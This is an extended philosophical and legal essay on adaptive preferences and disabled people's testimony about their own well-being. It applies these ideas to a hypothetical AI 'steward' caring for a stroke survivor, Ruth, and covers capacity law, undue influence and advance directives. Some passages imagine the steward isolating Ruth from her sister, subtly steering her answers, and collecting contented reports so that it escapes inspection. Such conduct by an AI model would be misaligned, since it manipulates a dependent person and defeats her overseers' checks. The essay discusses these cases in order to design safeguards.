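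The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes adaptation to disability as processes that include learning new skills, changing one's goals, comparing oneself with different people, and getting used to unpleasant experiences. For a hedonist or a desire theorist, these changes may really improve Ruth's life. An objective-list theorist could count the new skills as a gain but would give the other changes little weight beyond any pleasure they bring. The steward therefore can't dismiss her contentment as "mere adaptation" without taking a position on what makes a life go well.

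### Barnes's demand for independent evidence

Elizabeth Barnes has given the most influential reply on behalf of disabled people, directed at Sen and Nussbaum's version of the argument. Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo describe her reply in their review of her book *The Minority Body* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In Sen and Nussbaum's version, a preference is adaptive if it arose because the person's options were limited and it is a preference for something worse. Limited options alone can't be enough, because men can't become pregnant, give birth or breastfeed, and nobody dismisses a man's contentment with being male on those grounds.

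The charge must therefore rest on the claim that the disabled person has settled for something worse. But she and her critic disagree about whether disability makes a life worse. If he discards her testimony because disability is bad, and then cites the lack of reliable testimony to the contrary as proof that it is bad, he has argued in a circle. He needs independent evidence that her life is worse. Barnes does not accept a strong feeling that disability is bad as such evidence, because people once had the same feeling about being gay and being female.

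Her charge of circularity doesn't apply to Elster's version, because a critic can ask how a preference came about without assuming anything about disability. But the critic then has to ask the same question about everyone's preferences. The encyclopedia argues that any test for adaptive preferences should treat disability the same way as moving abroad, divorcing or having a child. Many parents say they wouldn't have it any other way, and few could prove that they reached this view by conscious reflection.

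Campbell and Stramondo agree with Barnes that critics may not simply assume that disabled people's contentment is adaptive, but they worry that the same objection applies to her. If she assumes that the contentment is not adaptive, she seems to presuppose that disabled people's situation is no worse than anyone else's, which is also in dispute. Both sides might then have to set aside disabled people's testimony. This would weaken Barnes's position more than her critics', because her case that disability is neutral relies heavily on that testimony.

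The philosopher Hilary Yancey proposes a way out of the deadlock. She argues that we should trust what people say about a matter when we recognise that they are in a position to know it, unless we have a defeater, which is a specific reason to stop trusting them. People are ordinarily in the best position to know the subjective part of their own well-being. So if a disabled woman says she is happy, anyone who doubts her has to provide a defeater, and she doesn't have to prove that her preferences are sound. Yancey considers some general candidates, including contrary testimony from other disabled people, irrational adaptive preferences and low expectations of life, and argues that none of them shifts the burden of proof for disabled people as a group. There may still be a defeater in a particular case.

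Yancey's principle amounts to presumptive deference about what to believe, and it answers Campbell and Stramondo's worry fairly well. A listener can trust a speaker's report by default, as she would trust a report of a headache, without assuming that disability is harmless. But how far the principle applies depends on what the speaker can know.

### What lived experience can support

When disabled people speak well of their lives, they may be making claims of different strengths. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, distinguishes three: that a person is happy and values being disabled, that disability doesn't make her worse off, and that disabled people in general are no worse off than others. Her experience is excellent evidence of how she feels and what she values, but much weaker evidence of how her life compares with one she never had. Marsh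 feels sure that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than he is as a philosopher in Minnesota, but admits that he probably doesn't know this. A woman deaf from birth is in a similar position when she says that she would have been no happier hearing, and so is a hearing man who is certain that deafness would have made him miserable.

Some disabled people also disagree with the claim about disabled people in general. Marsh quotes Eric Steinhart, who calls his own disabilities "natural evils" that would remain evils even if all stigma disappeared. Marsh also quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who writes that her bone disorder is not good, however much wisdom and love come from living with it.

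When Ruth says "I'm content", she isn't making a comparison, so Marsh's doubts about comparisons don't apply. If she added that the stroke had left her no worse off, the steward would have more reason to hesitate, although she lived for decades without its effects and so knows both conditions. Even then, as Marsh notes, the misery of the change itself could have lowered her lifetime well-being, whatever she thinks of her present condition.

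Doubting what people say about how they feel can wrong them as well as mislead the doubter. Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility, as when police officers disbelieve a man because he is black. Barnes argues that people commit this injustice when they dismiss disabled people who say they value being disabled. Marsh agrees, and thinks that even failing to believe these people seems unjust. He is less willing to see prejudice in every doubt about how they compare life with and without their disability. For example, someone may reasonably think that a brother who was born blind isn't well placed to say whether sight would have improved his life.

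A steward that had learned to discount disabled people's reports would commit the same injustice, even if it felt no contempt. Its developers could test for this by giving it identical answers from people with and without a disability and checking whether it weighted them differently. They would need evidence about the reports' accuracy to justify any difference.

Marsh doesn't think Barnes's arguments settle the matter. A sceptic can reply that contentment counts as adaptive only where the situation really is worse, and that being gay or female is not worse. Another problem is that Barnes's appeal to past mistakes about minorities seems to require us to believe a hermit who can't enjoy other people's company, doesn't want to, and says that this is just another way of being. Many people think he is missing something important, but Marsh knows of no compelling argument that he is. Ruth at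 her window is more like the hermit than like most of the disabled writers in this debate, many of whom describe lives full of work and friends.

Marsh begins his own case for trust with the fact that everyone adapts. He writes that about 80 per cent of people have an optimism bias and that people are not clearly much happier than they were a hundred years ago, despite longer lives, more wealth and more education. If a steward discounts the contentment of Ruth, who is disabled, because people get used to things, it should, to be consistent, also discount the contentment of her healthy neighbours. It would then have no trustworthy standard of a good life to judge hers by.

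He also argues from moral risk. Someone who wrongly refuses to believe disabled people may hurt and disrespect them, and the question is too uncertain for anyone to take that risk lightly. Marsh concedes that overly cheerful beliefs could also harm disabled people if those beliefs led others to provide fewer resources. For a steward, the balance of these risks depends on how it acts on its doubts. Sending a driver to Ruth's door would burden her much more than asking her another question on Wednesday.

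### Whether the reply also protects contentment under oppression

Barnes tries to distinguish a contented wheelchair user from a contented wife whose household denies her money and schooling. The rule that nobody may call contentment adaptive without independent evidence that the person's situation is worse might seem to apply equally to both. As Begon reports, Barnes would trust preferences that arise from what a person is intrinsically, such as her sex, sexuality or disability, but distrust those that arise from extrinsic influences, above all social wrongs. Her argument therefore does not defend the contentment of the kidnapped man who grows fond of his captor.

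Begon finds this distinction hard to draw for disability. Deaf people may be shut out of meaningful work because employers and schools cater only for the hearing. If some of them came to think such work unimportant, their treatment rather than their deafness would have influenced that preference. Chronic pain, however, limits a person's life in ways that no change in society could fully remove.

Barnes's demand for independent evidence can also be tested directly on cases of oppression. The Bengal widows pose no difficulty, because others could observe their malnutrition. In *Replies to Commentaries*, Barnes (2020) defends her view that disability is a mere difference but writes that a similar view of health disparities "would be a disaster". She says poor health is not as good as vibrant health, although a person in poor health may have a high level of well-being. Marsh points out that,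 for victims of Stockholm syndrome, Barnes can cite what is known about the psychological effects of captivity on their reliability as witnesses.

A harder case is a woman who is healthy, well fed and safe, has never had the chance to earn money or own property, and says she is content. Medical tests would not contradict her. One can show that the arrangement is unjust without consulting her, but inferring from this that her life is going badly for her assumes what she denies. The critics' fear is therefore partly justified, because Barnes's argument does protect her account of her own welfare from being dismissed, but it protects the arrangement from criticism only if justice depends on how content people are.

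### Poor guides to well-being and poor guides to justice

Begon makes that last point precise by distinguishing two ways a preference can be adaptive. A preference is *well-being adaptive* if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, so that she would be better off if she gave it up and got what she then wanted. It is *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what she and others are entitled to. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, because he would be better off wanting the grapes and reaching them, but he isn't entitled to them. The preference of a kidnap victim who no longer wants to be free is adaptive in both ways.

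The widows' preferences may have been justice adaptive without being well-being adaptive. Begon draws here on the philosopher Serene Khader, who objects to accounts that treat deprived people as defective agents. A widow whose circumstances are unlikely to change may reasonably put her children's food before her own, because she cares more about them than about herself or because well-fed children will be able to look after her later. Her preference can then serve her interests well in a terrible situation. On Khader's view, calling such preferences adaptive marks them as a matter for social concern and need not imply that the widow's reasoning is faulty. Her acceptance of hunger is still no reason to send the doctor to somebody else. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, adds that all adaptive preferences are non-autonomous but only well-being adaptive preferences are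 irrational.

Begon identifies justice-adaptive preferences by looking at the opportunities people had when they formed those preferences. A monk who chose poverty from among several possible lives can reliably say that he doesn't need possessions, but a woman who has never had money of her own can't reliably say that nobody needs it. Nussbaum tests whether people value the central capabilities on her list, which risks counting only the views of those who already agree with it. Begon asks only whether people have had these opportunities. Those who haven't lose their influence over the general list of entitlements but keep control of their own lives. She writes that most theorists of this school think it either counterproductive or wrong to force an opportunity on someone who declines it.

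This suits Ruth's case because the steward can believe she is content and still refuse to treat her contentment as a reason to give her less. It would keep the money for a driver in her budget, tell her it is there, and leave it unspent if she preferred the window. The distinction matters more when a steward looks after many people. If it gave the most carers' hours to the people who complained most, it would repeat the mistake of the official in Bengal, even if everyone had described their feelings accurately.

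### "You'll be glad I did it"

A steward that doubts Ruth's present contentment might appeal to her future contentment instead, predicting that after six months at the day centre she would be glad it had made her go. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) calls this reasoning "Predictive Glad" and argues that it can't justify a decision made for someone else.

Howard's most vivid example is a story told by the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown of the Fratellini family. The clown fondly recalled that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Even if the father had correctly predicted that his son would be glad, it would still have been wrong to break the boy's legs. Howard argues that the mistake is to consider only one future. The injury helped form the values that make the clown glad of it. If his father had spared him, he would presumably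 have grown up glad of that and horrified at the alternative.

The same flaw appears where the right decision is much less obvious. A hearing mother must decide whether her deaf baby son should get a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve. He may grow up glad that she declined, because he values his deafness and the Deaf community, or glad that she accepted, because he can hear speech. Each prediction, taken alone, seems to justify the choice that would make it true. Howard still thinks future attitudes can help to justify a decision, if the person making it considers the attitudes that would follow from every relevant option.

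The steward would therefore have to predict how Ruth would feel in six months if it left her alone. If she would be glad whether she went or stayed, her gladness gives it no reason to intervene. It would have some reason if she would be glad to have gone but, left at home, would come to wish that someone had pushed her. Even then the prediction would not be enough, because the steward doesn't have the authority to decide for a competent woman of 61. Howard sets the question of authority aside by discussing parents, who usually have the authority to decide for a baby.

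### Preferences as a target for AI systems

The philosopher Iason Gabriel brought adaptation into the debate about AI in 2020, when he compared several things a system might be built to follow, including instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and moral values. He objected to following the preferences people reveal in their choices partly because those who have had few opportunities may want less, mistakenly believing that less is all they can hope for. He cited Sen on people reconciled to deprivation. A system that gave them what they chose would be acting on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. He did not think the problem would disappear if the system instead followed the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. The system would then have to correct the preferences it observed, and a fully informed person may still want things that harm her.

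Gabriel's objection concerns preferences that people already have when the system arrives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) extends it to preferences that the system helps to produce. An AI delegate may faithfully pursue a person's stated objective while gradually reducing her capacity to revise it. The paper argues that satisfying a preference induced this way is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with a commitment she has reflected on and could change. For example, Ruth might sincerely say every Sunday that she wants the steward to handle her money, but two years of never seeing a bill may have left her unable to want anything else.

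It doesn't follow that the steward should try to correct Ruth. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that institutions already deliberately shape some preferences, such as those for smoking, and that feminist and critical race scholars reject taking preferences at face value where power is unequal. A steward could treat those precedents as permission to change her wishes until they matched its list of goods. The paper also holds designers responsible for the interactions through which preferences form. That responsibility would apply to a steward's attempts to correct an adaptive preference as much as to its part in causing one.

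### People who have grown up under AI care

What follows extends these philosophers' arguments to people raised by machines, a case they did not consider. Suppose Ruth's great-niece Ines has had a steward since birth, and so has everyone she has ever met. Her steward taught her to read, introduced her to most of her friends and deals with whatever she finds difficult. At thirty, she says she is content and can't see why anyone would want to run their own affairs.

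Elster's test helps little here, because all children acquire many of their preferences without noticing, whoever raises them. Nussbaum's list includes practical reason, so on her account Ines's preference looks adaptive. Ines could reply, as Barnes does, that this assumes her way of living is worse. But Barnes's trust in intrinsic features won't help her, because dependence on a steward, unlike deafness, is an arrangement that somebody made for her. Still, Barnes distrusts such influences mainly when they involve a wrong, and whether it was wrong to raise Ines this way is the question in dispute.

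Begon's test has a different problem. She holds that the central capabilities change with what people can reasonably expect. On her view, sixteenth-century people who were as hungry and ill as the Bengal widows did not have justice-adaptive preferences if they had the opportunities central to life in their own century. The widows did, because their contemporaries could expect better. If nobody in Ines's world expects to manage without a steward, the opportunity to do so may no longer count as a central capability, and her preference will pass the test because everyone else has adapted too. Begon designed the test for deprived people who live among better-off ones, but nobody around Ines is better off.

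Older records don't fully make up for their absence. Ines could read what people wrote about their lives before stewards existed, but those people had also adapted to poor conditions, including bureaucracy, overwork and early death. Their pride in managing alone may have been sour grapes too.

Malnutrition, untreated pain and early death would still count against a steward, whatever its wards say, and they can also be used to test the reports. Suppose a fault delays dental treatment for thousands of people. If the same number still say they are content, their reports are a poor measure even of toothache, and nobody should rely on them to detect something as subtle as a stunted life. If their ratings fall, the reports at least reflect pain, although they may still miss harms that people have no words for.

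Differences between stewards could provide more evidence. Some stewards might do nearly everything for the people in their care, while others teach them to cook, budget and argue with officials. Each group would have adapted to its own upbringing, so neither could serve as a neutral standard. But researchers could give adults from each group a fair chance to try what the other upbringing offers, then ask which they would rather have had. This would apply Howard's requirement across a population. If each group preferred its own upbringing, the answers would not show which was better. They would be informative if many people from the first group wished they had learned these skills and hardly anyone from the second wished they had not.

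The results of a trial period without a steward would need careful interpretation. Someone who had to pay her first bill at thirty would probably hate the trial. Campbell and Stramondo stress that becoming disabled has "transition costs", which are separate from the disadvantages of being disabled, and leaving a steward would have them too. If Ines were miserable in the first month, that would show that leaving is hard, but it would be little evidence about whether life with a steward is better. She would need lessons and enough time to become competent before her opinion of independence counted for much.

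Disabled people's favourable testimony is also more credible because others, like Steinhart and Dollar, say openly that they hate their disabilities, which shows that unfavourable reports get through. If none of a million people under one steward ever said they hated their circumstances, the most likely explanation would be that something was stopping people from saying it, or from forming the thought.

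Barnes thinks disability is neutral in the sense that it can be good, bad or indifferent for someone, depending on what it is combined with. Dependence on a steward may still be neutral in the same sense. Ruth already relies on carers to wash her, and it would be a mistake to count every such hour as a loss. A steward that took over Ines's paperwork might free her to become a fine cellist, and pitying her for not filling in her own tax return would be much the same mistake as outsiders make when they pity wheelchair users.

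The comparison with deafness fails because a steward has power over Ines. It can have interests of its own and decide to treat her worse, and she can't check its judgement or easily leave. According to the encyclopedia, several political philosophers have argued that justice is concerned less with overall well-being than with specific goods, such as opportunities, and with relationships free of domination. On that view, Ines could be right that her life is going well and still have a complaint that her dependence is unjust, even if it is neutral for her welfare. Unlike a complaint based on Begon's test, this one doesn't require any of her contemporaries to be better off.

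The moral risks also differ from those in the case of disability. Disabled people who say that their lives are good are usually contradicting what more powerful people assume about them. When Ines says that she is happy to depend on her steward, her report suits the steward or the company behind it. If everyone believes her and she is mistaken, people may lose the ability to live without stewards within a generation, with nobody left to teach it. These risks don't make her report false, but they are a reason to preserve some of those skills while she lives as she likes.

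## What law and care practice show about deferring to dependent people

Courts have long had to decide how far to believe a dependent person who says she is fine, sometimes when the person who benefits from her answer also takes care of her. Most of their rules concern people's decisions, so they bear more directly on Ruth's right to choose than on how well she judges her own welfare. But a British ruling from 2026 gives legal effect to contentment itself, and much older law on gifts and guarantees deals with consent that may have resulted from a trusted person's influence.

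### Best interests or will and preferences

England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that Ruth can make each decision herself. She loses the right to make a particular decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. Nobody may treat her as incapable merely because she chooses unwisely. Ruth can't manage money, but she may be able to decide how to spend an afternoon. If so, the steward must leave her at the window, because the Act's best-interests test applies only when a person can't make the decision herself.

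Suppose a second stroke leaves her unable to weigh what the day centre would offer. Whoever decides for her must now act in her best interests. Parliament left that phrase undefined because the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers such a wide range of decisions, according to the Act's official notes. The decision-maker must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, the values that would have influenced her, and the views of people involved in her care. He must also help her take part as far as he can, and consider whether something less restrictive would work as well. If he reasonably believes that the day centre is best for her, he may send her there although she says she is content at home. This is close to evidential deference, with no fixed weight for her answer. The AI steward could not make this decision as her welfare attorney, because only an individual aged 18 or over can hold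 that role.

Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life and obliges states to provide the support they may need to exercise it. In *General comment No. 1*, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2014) distinguishes legal capacity, the power to hold rights and act on them, from mental capacity, the skill of making decisions. It says that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity. If nobody can establish what a person wants after significant efforts, those around her must act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences, not on her best interests.

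The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants states to abolish substitute decision-making. Its definition of the practice originally had three parts joined by "and", but in 2018 it changed the "and" to "or", so meeting any one part is now enough. Even a steward Ruth had chosen herself would be a substitute decision-maker if it booked the day centre because it judged this objectively best for her. To comply, it would have to find out whether she wanted to go, and her saying "I'm content" doesn't quite settle that. It might show her photographs of the place, or take her for an hour if she was willing. The committee bases deference on equality. It doesn't seem to assume that people are always right about their own good, since it also defends their right to take risks and make mistakes.

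The two standards differ more when the assessor is much more capable than the person assessed. Under the Act, Ruth has to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option, and a steward might foresee far more of them than any doctor. If it judged people against everything it could foresee, nobody would have capacity to decide anything. The Act prevents this by requiring only that the person understand a simple explanation, and by requiring that any inability come from an impairment. The second requirement fully protects Ruth's healthy neighbour, but not Ruth, who has had a stroke. The committee objects that two people may weigh the same information equally badly, yet only the one with the diagnosis loses the right to decide.

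### Support and its critics

The committee wants support to replace all substitute decision-making. Support might be a trusted friend who helps with a contract, a bank that explains an account in plain language, or a statement of wishes written before a crisis. In *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* (2015), Freeman and colleagues, several of them prominent psychiatrists, argued that the policy would hurt the people it was meant to protect. A man in a severe psychosis may refuse the treatment that would restore his ability to choose, and then lose his health, his liberty or his life. If the law treats everyone as having full legal capacity at all times, courts may also lose their grounds for diverting mentally ill defendants from prison.

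The committee's answer is partly empirical. It states that forced treatment is ineffective and has traumatised many who went through it, but it names no studies. In *State Intervention in the Lives of People with Disabilities* (2017), the legal scholars Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake replied more carefully, arguing for a disability-neutral framework in which the state may step in to prevent serious harm if the same rule applies to everyone. This framework deals fairly well with the man whose life is in danger, but it does less for a man who gives away his savings during a manic episode, because the state doesn't stop anyone else from giving away theirs.

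George Szmukler, a psychiatrist, proposed a compromise in 2019. He defines a person's "will" as her settled values and commitments, and her "preferences" as what she wants now. When illness makes the two conflict, overriding the preference may respect the will. The distinction is attractive, but a steward could easily abuse it. A steward with years of Ruth's remarks on file could find a settled value to set against almost anything she says now.

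Nobody has shown how well supported decision-making works as a replacement for guardianship. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013), in *Supported Decision-Making: A Viable Alternative to Guardianship?*, found almost no evidence about how people in these arrangements reach decisions or how good the decisions are. Many evaluations since have followed small pilot schemes and asked volunteers and their supporters whether they felt more confident or satisfied. Participants often say yes, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much the scheme contributed.

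The best trials test one narrow form of support, the joint crisis plan, in which a psychiatric patient and the clinical team agree beforehand what should happen in a relapse. Henderson and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 160 people in England to have a plan or not. Over the next 15 months, 13 per cent of those with a plan experienced compulsory admission or treatment, compared with 27 per cent of those without one. Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) repeated the test with 569 people and found almost no difference (18 per cent with a plan, 20 per cent without). They suspected that some clinical teams had never really included the patients' wishes in the plans. De Jong and colleagues (2016) pooled the randomised trials of advance statements, including these two, and estimated that the statements reduced compulsory admissions by 23 per cent, with a range of uncertainty from 40 per cent to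 almost nothing.

A fall in compulsory admissions means that fewer people had a decision made for them. It doesn't show that the decisions they made were their own, because a patient who had absorbed his psychiatrist's opinions would not be counted as a compulsory admission either. These trials did not measure how often people adopt their supporter's view, which anyone designing an AI steward would want to know.

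### When contentment counts as consent

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that deprives someone of liberty must provide legal safeguards. From 2014, after the *Cheshire West* decision, British law applied these to anyone who lacked the capacity to agree to their care arrangements, lived under continuous supervision and control, and was not free to leave, even if they seemed happy. Seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled that decision on 2 June 2026, according to the court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). A person without that capacity can now give valid consent to her confinement if she has a basic awareness of how she lives and can communicate whether she is happy or unhappy with it.

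The court said that such a person's attitude carries "significant, indeed usually decisive weight", whether she accepts the arrangements or objects to them, according to a barristers' summary of the ruling (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, eds., 2026). Silence can count as tacit consent if she understands her situation and has had a realistic opportunity to object. Her compliance may carry less weight if staff give her sedatives that could suppress objections, and a court must not infer consent if there is serious doubt about her attitude. The ruling therefore makes deference the default for people whom courts had previously disbelieved on principle.

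One of the court's examples shows how hard the exceptions may be to apply. MEG, a young woman, lived in a small residential home run by the health service. She took tranquillisers and had outbursts, and staff sometimes physically restrained her. The justices considered her happy enough there to have consented. They noted that staff had not given the medication to stop her forming a view, and that it did not seem to have done so. Only the second point bears on whether her calm was evidence of consent, because a drug can suppress an objection whatever the reason for prescribing it.

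*UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (Walker, 2026) reports that disability charities were alarmed by a ruling that gave such weight to disabled people's feelings. Oliver Lewis, the barrister for three charities that intervened in the case, said that a disabled person might seem to consent because of pressure, a closed institutional culture, or fear of a carer she depends on. The safeguards under the old rule included two independent assessors, a representative and a route to court. A person who appears content may now lose all of these, including the assessor who might have discovered that she was frightened.

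However, reviewing everybody is expensive. Walker gives about 13,000 cases in England in the year before *Cheshire West*, ten times as many the year after, and 364,900 applications in 2024–25. Local authorities said they were overwhelmed. They have to choose whom to review, but if contented people escape review, those who care for them have a reason to obtain contented answers. A steward that asked Ruth every Sunday how she was, and avoided inspection whenever she said "fine", would have the same incentive. Inspecting some contented people at random would weaken that incentive without requiring an inspector for everyone.

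### The safeguards in Article 12(4)

The United Nations convention requires safeguards for all measures relating to the exercise of legal capacity. Those measures must respect the person's rights, will and preferences and meet several other conditions. Its drafters had human guardians and supporters in mind, but an AI steward would meet some of the conditions more easily than a person would.

**Freedom from conflict of interest.** An AI steward does not stand to inherit from Ruth, which removes a common temptation. The company that runs it may still profit when she buys more services or becomes unable to leave. Her reports create another conflict because they are also used to judge the steward's performance. A different system could collect them, but this would help little if the same company ran both. English law limits some of the damage a conflict can do without trying to eliminate the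 conflict. For example, an attorney who manages Ruth's money may use it to buy himself a reasonable birthday present, but he may not give himself her house.

**Freedom from undue influence.** The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities looks for signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between supporter and supported. A steward could be more open than a human carer because it can keep a full record of what it said. But that record might show none of these signs even if the steward influenced Ruth, for example by asking about her week after a pleasant call or by making the day centre sound slightly tiring.

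Proportionality requires support to fit the person's circumstances. A steward could probably meet this condition better than the others. A court can't write a hundred separate orders for one woman, but a steward could pay her gas bill automatically, ask before it spends more than £50, and never comment on her friends. Safeguards must also be stronger for measures that affect her rights more, and someone other than the steward should decide which measures those are.

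**The shortest time possible.** Software can give the steward's authority an expiry date and require Ruth to renew it. After two years without seeing a bill, however, she may have no practical alternative to renewing. The committee says support should build people's skills so they can manage with less of it if they wish, and that they must be free to end or change it at any time. Ruth would have more of a choice about renewing if the steward taught her to read her bank statements, or if she could switch to a competing steward.

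**Regular review by a competent, independent and impartial authority.** A steward can't meet this condition through its own good conduct, because the review has to come from outside. Competence and independence may also conflict. A human inspector is independent of the steward but, by definition, can't fully check its judgement. Another AI system might be able to, but if the same company had trained it on similar data, it might share the steward's errors. A human inspector can still check simpler things, such as whether Ruth has an untreated infection, whether her money has gone where the accounts show, and whether her sister's letters reach her. Article 16 of the convention separately requires independent monitoring of services for disabled people, to prevent abuse. Neither article makes that monitoring depend on whether the residents complain.

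### Undue influence and the burden of proof

*Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge*, the leading English case on undue influence, involved ordinary marriages. The House of Lords (2001) decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his business, and later claimed that he had used undue influence to make her sign. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, explained that undue influence may involve threats or pressure but doesn't have to. Someone may come to rely on another person to look after her affairs, and he may take unfair advantage of this without any overt act of persuasion.

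Because that kind of influence leaves little direct evidence, the law shifts part of the burden of proof. The person complaining normally has to prove that she placed trust in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her, and point to a transaction that the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship don't readily explain. If he then produces no satisfactory evidence to the contrary, the court can infer that he abused his influence. Between guardian and ward, or doctor and patient, she doesn't have to prove the trust, because the law presumes irrebuttably that the guardian or doctor had influence over her. It doesn't presume from the relationship alone that he misused it. Otherwise, as Nicholls pointed out, a child's Christmas present to a parent would look like the result of wrongdoing. The greater the disadvantage to the weaker party, the more convincing the explanation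 has to be.

The burden of proof can shift without any evidence of bad behaviour. In *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013), as summarised by Maitland Chambers, a mother had come to depend on her daughter for help with her finances and made several transactions that called for an explanation. The judge found no evidence that the daughter had coerced her, or had turned her against the rest of the family by persuading her that nobody else did anything for her, but the daughter still had to rebut the presumption of undue influence. In a 2002 Court of Appeal judgment, Sir Martin Nourse quoted the Victorian reason for this rule, which is that courts step in to prevent the abuse of such relationships, whether or not the recipient did anything wrong.

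A steward's relationship to Ruth is much like a guardian's to a ward, so a court that followed *Etridge* would have good reason to presume influence from the start. Her ordinary Sunday answer, like the Christmas present, would need no defence. But suppose the steward stops arranging visits from her sister, which are troublesome to organise. Over the next few months, Ruth says she has never been happier and asks the steward to take charge of her savings too. Her answers now suit the steward, and ordinary motives don't readily explain them. The steward, or the company behind it, would have to produce evidence that the answers were her own. It could show how it had worded its questions and what it had told her about her sister. It could also let her talk to somebody it had not chosen, in a conversation it could not hear.

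Nicholls observed that a person may fully understand a gift and still make it under somebody else's influence. So neither outside advice nor a certificate that Ruth understood everything would by itself prove that she acted freely. More information, the usual remedy for a doubtful choice, solves only part of the problem. A steward might explain the savings plan to Ruth flawlessly and still influence her choice, because it has spent a year becoming the only one she trusts.

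The analogy is weaker for remedies. A court can return a house, but it can't restore the opinion Ruth had of her sister in the spring. At most, it could stop the steward from using a suspect report to justify a decision or keep its contract. The doctrine also relies on a judge who can tell a true explanation from a merely convincing one. A steward far more capable than the judge might always be able to give a convincing one, so the evidence would have to come from people and records the steward doesn't control.

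### Margo's earlier wishes and present contentment

What a dependent person says now may also conflict with what she said in the past. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. She opened her mystery novel at a different place each day, painted much the same picture again and again, and seemed to him one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia. If she now had pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, her earlier refusal would apply to them.

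Dworkin concluded that doctors should respect the document. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure Margo takes in painting, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes her life a good one as a whole. He thought she could no longer form opinions about her critical interests, so only the earlier Margo had authority over them. He fully accepted that Margo was happy but denied that her happiness settled what the doctors should do.

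Rebecca Dresser, in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), objected that many people take life as it comes and don't much mind whether the end of it fits the rest. She also pointed out that the earlier Margo signed without knowing what dementia would be like for her, and that the present Margo can't reconsider. The survey evidence that healthy people predicted much worse moods on dialysis than patients recorded supports this second point, but only if Margo signed because she expected to be miserable. If she foresaw a cheerful old age of repeated paintings and didn't want it, her forecast was correct, and the evidence doesn't weaken Dworkin's argument.

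In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's claim about what people with dementia can no longer do, arguing that someone can value a thing without surveying her whole life. It may be enough that she would think it a mistake to stop caring about it, or that her self-respect depends on it. Many people in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's meet this test even when they can't work out how to act on what they value, and carers should help them do so. Firlik mostly describes what Margo enjoys, so it is hard to tell whether she meets the test. To find out, somebody would have to ask her what mattered to her, not just whether she was happy.

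Neither legal standard resolves the case cleanly. In England a valid advance refusal binds doctors, but it loses its validity if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, and lawyers can argue over whether enjoying life counts as doing something. The committee endorses advance directives and lets people specify when theirs take effect and end, but it also requires respect for a person's autonomy at all times, including in a crisis. If Ruth told her sister at fifty that she would rather die than spend her days at a window, the steward should find out why. Her enjoyment of her Sundays can refute a prediction that she would be wretched, but it can't refute the reason "that isn't how I want to live."

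### People who cannot say how they are

According to Kelly and colleagues, the court held in its 2026 ruling that someone in a minimally conscious state, or too catatonic to show contentment or discontent, isn't deprived of liberty, because nobody is overriding her will. She therefore lacks the safeguards that come with a deprivation of liberty, as do people who show contentment. Somebody must still decide on her treatment, and both the Act and the committee would have that person consider what she would have wanted.

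Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed these preferences with them. If 68 per cent of patients would want a given treatment, a stranger who always guessed "yes" would be right just as often. Using real data, Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that predicting whatever most people preferred was as accurate as relying on elderly patients' chosen surrogates.

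Wendler and others therefore proposed a "patient preference predictor", a program that would infer an unconscious patient's wishes from the recorded preferences of similar people. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that this resembles convicting a defendant on statistics about people like him. Even if 70 per cent of women Ruth's age would refuse a feeding tube, that figure is not based on her reasons. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) replied that such objections give no reason to reject a tool that would more often get patients the treatment they would have chosen.

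In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) adapted the proposal to use large language models. They suggested fine-tuning a model on material specific to the patient, such as her writings and earlier treatment decisions, so that its predictions would reflect her own values. They called the idea technically feasible and ethically desirable. Sharadin rejected both claims in the title of a commentary on the paper.

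The personal version meets part of his earlier objection, since what Ruth wrote about her mother's last illness is evidence about Ruth in a way that her age group's average is not. But its accuracy still has to be tested, and the obvious test, hiding a competent person's answers and having the model predict them, covers only people who can still answer. Most of Ruth's writing also dates from before her stroke, so a model trained on it may reproduce the gloomy view of disability that healthy people tend to hold. To predict what she would say now, developers would need to learn how other people's answers changed after their own strokes. If they used her recent conversations instead, most of the text would come from talks with the steward.

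## Formal models of a steward that can change the reports it is judged by

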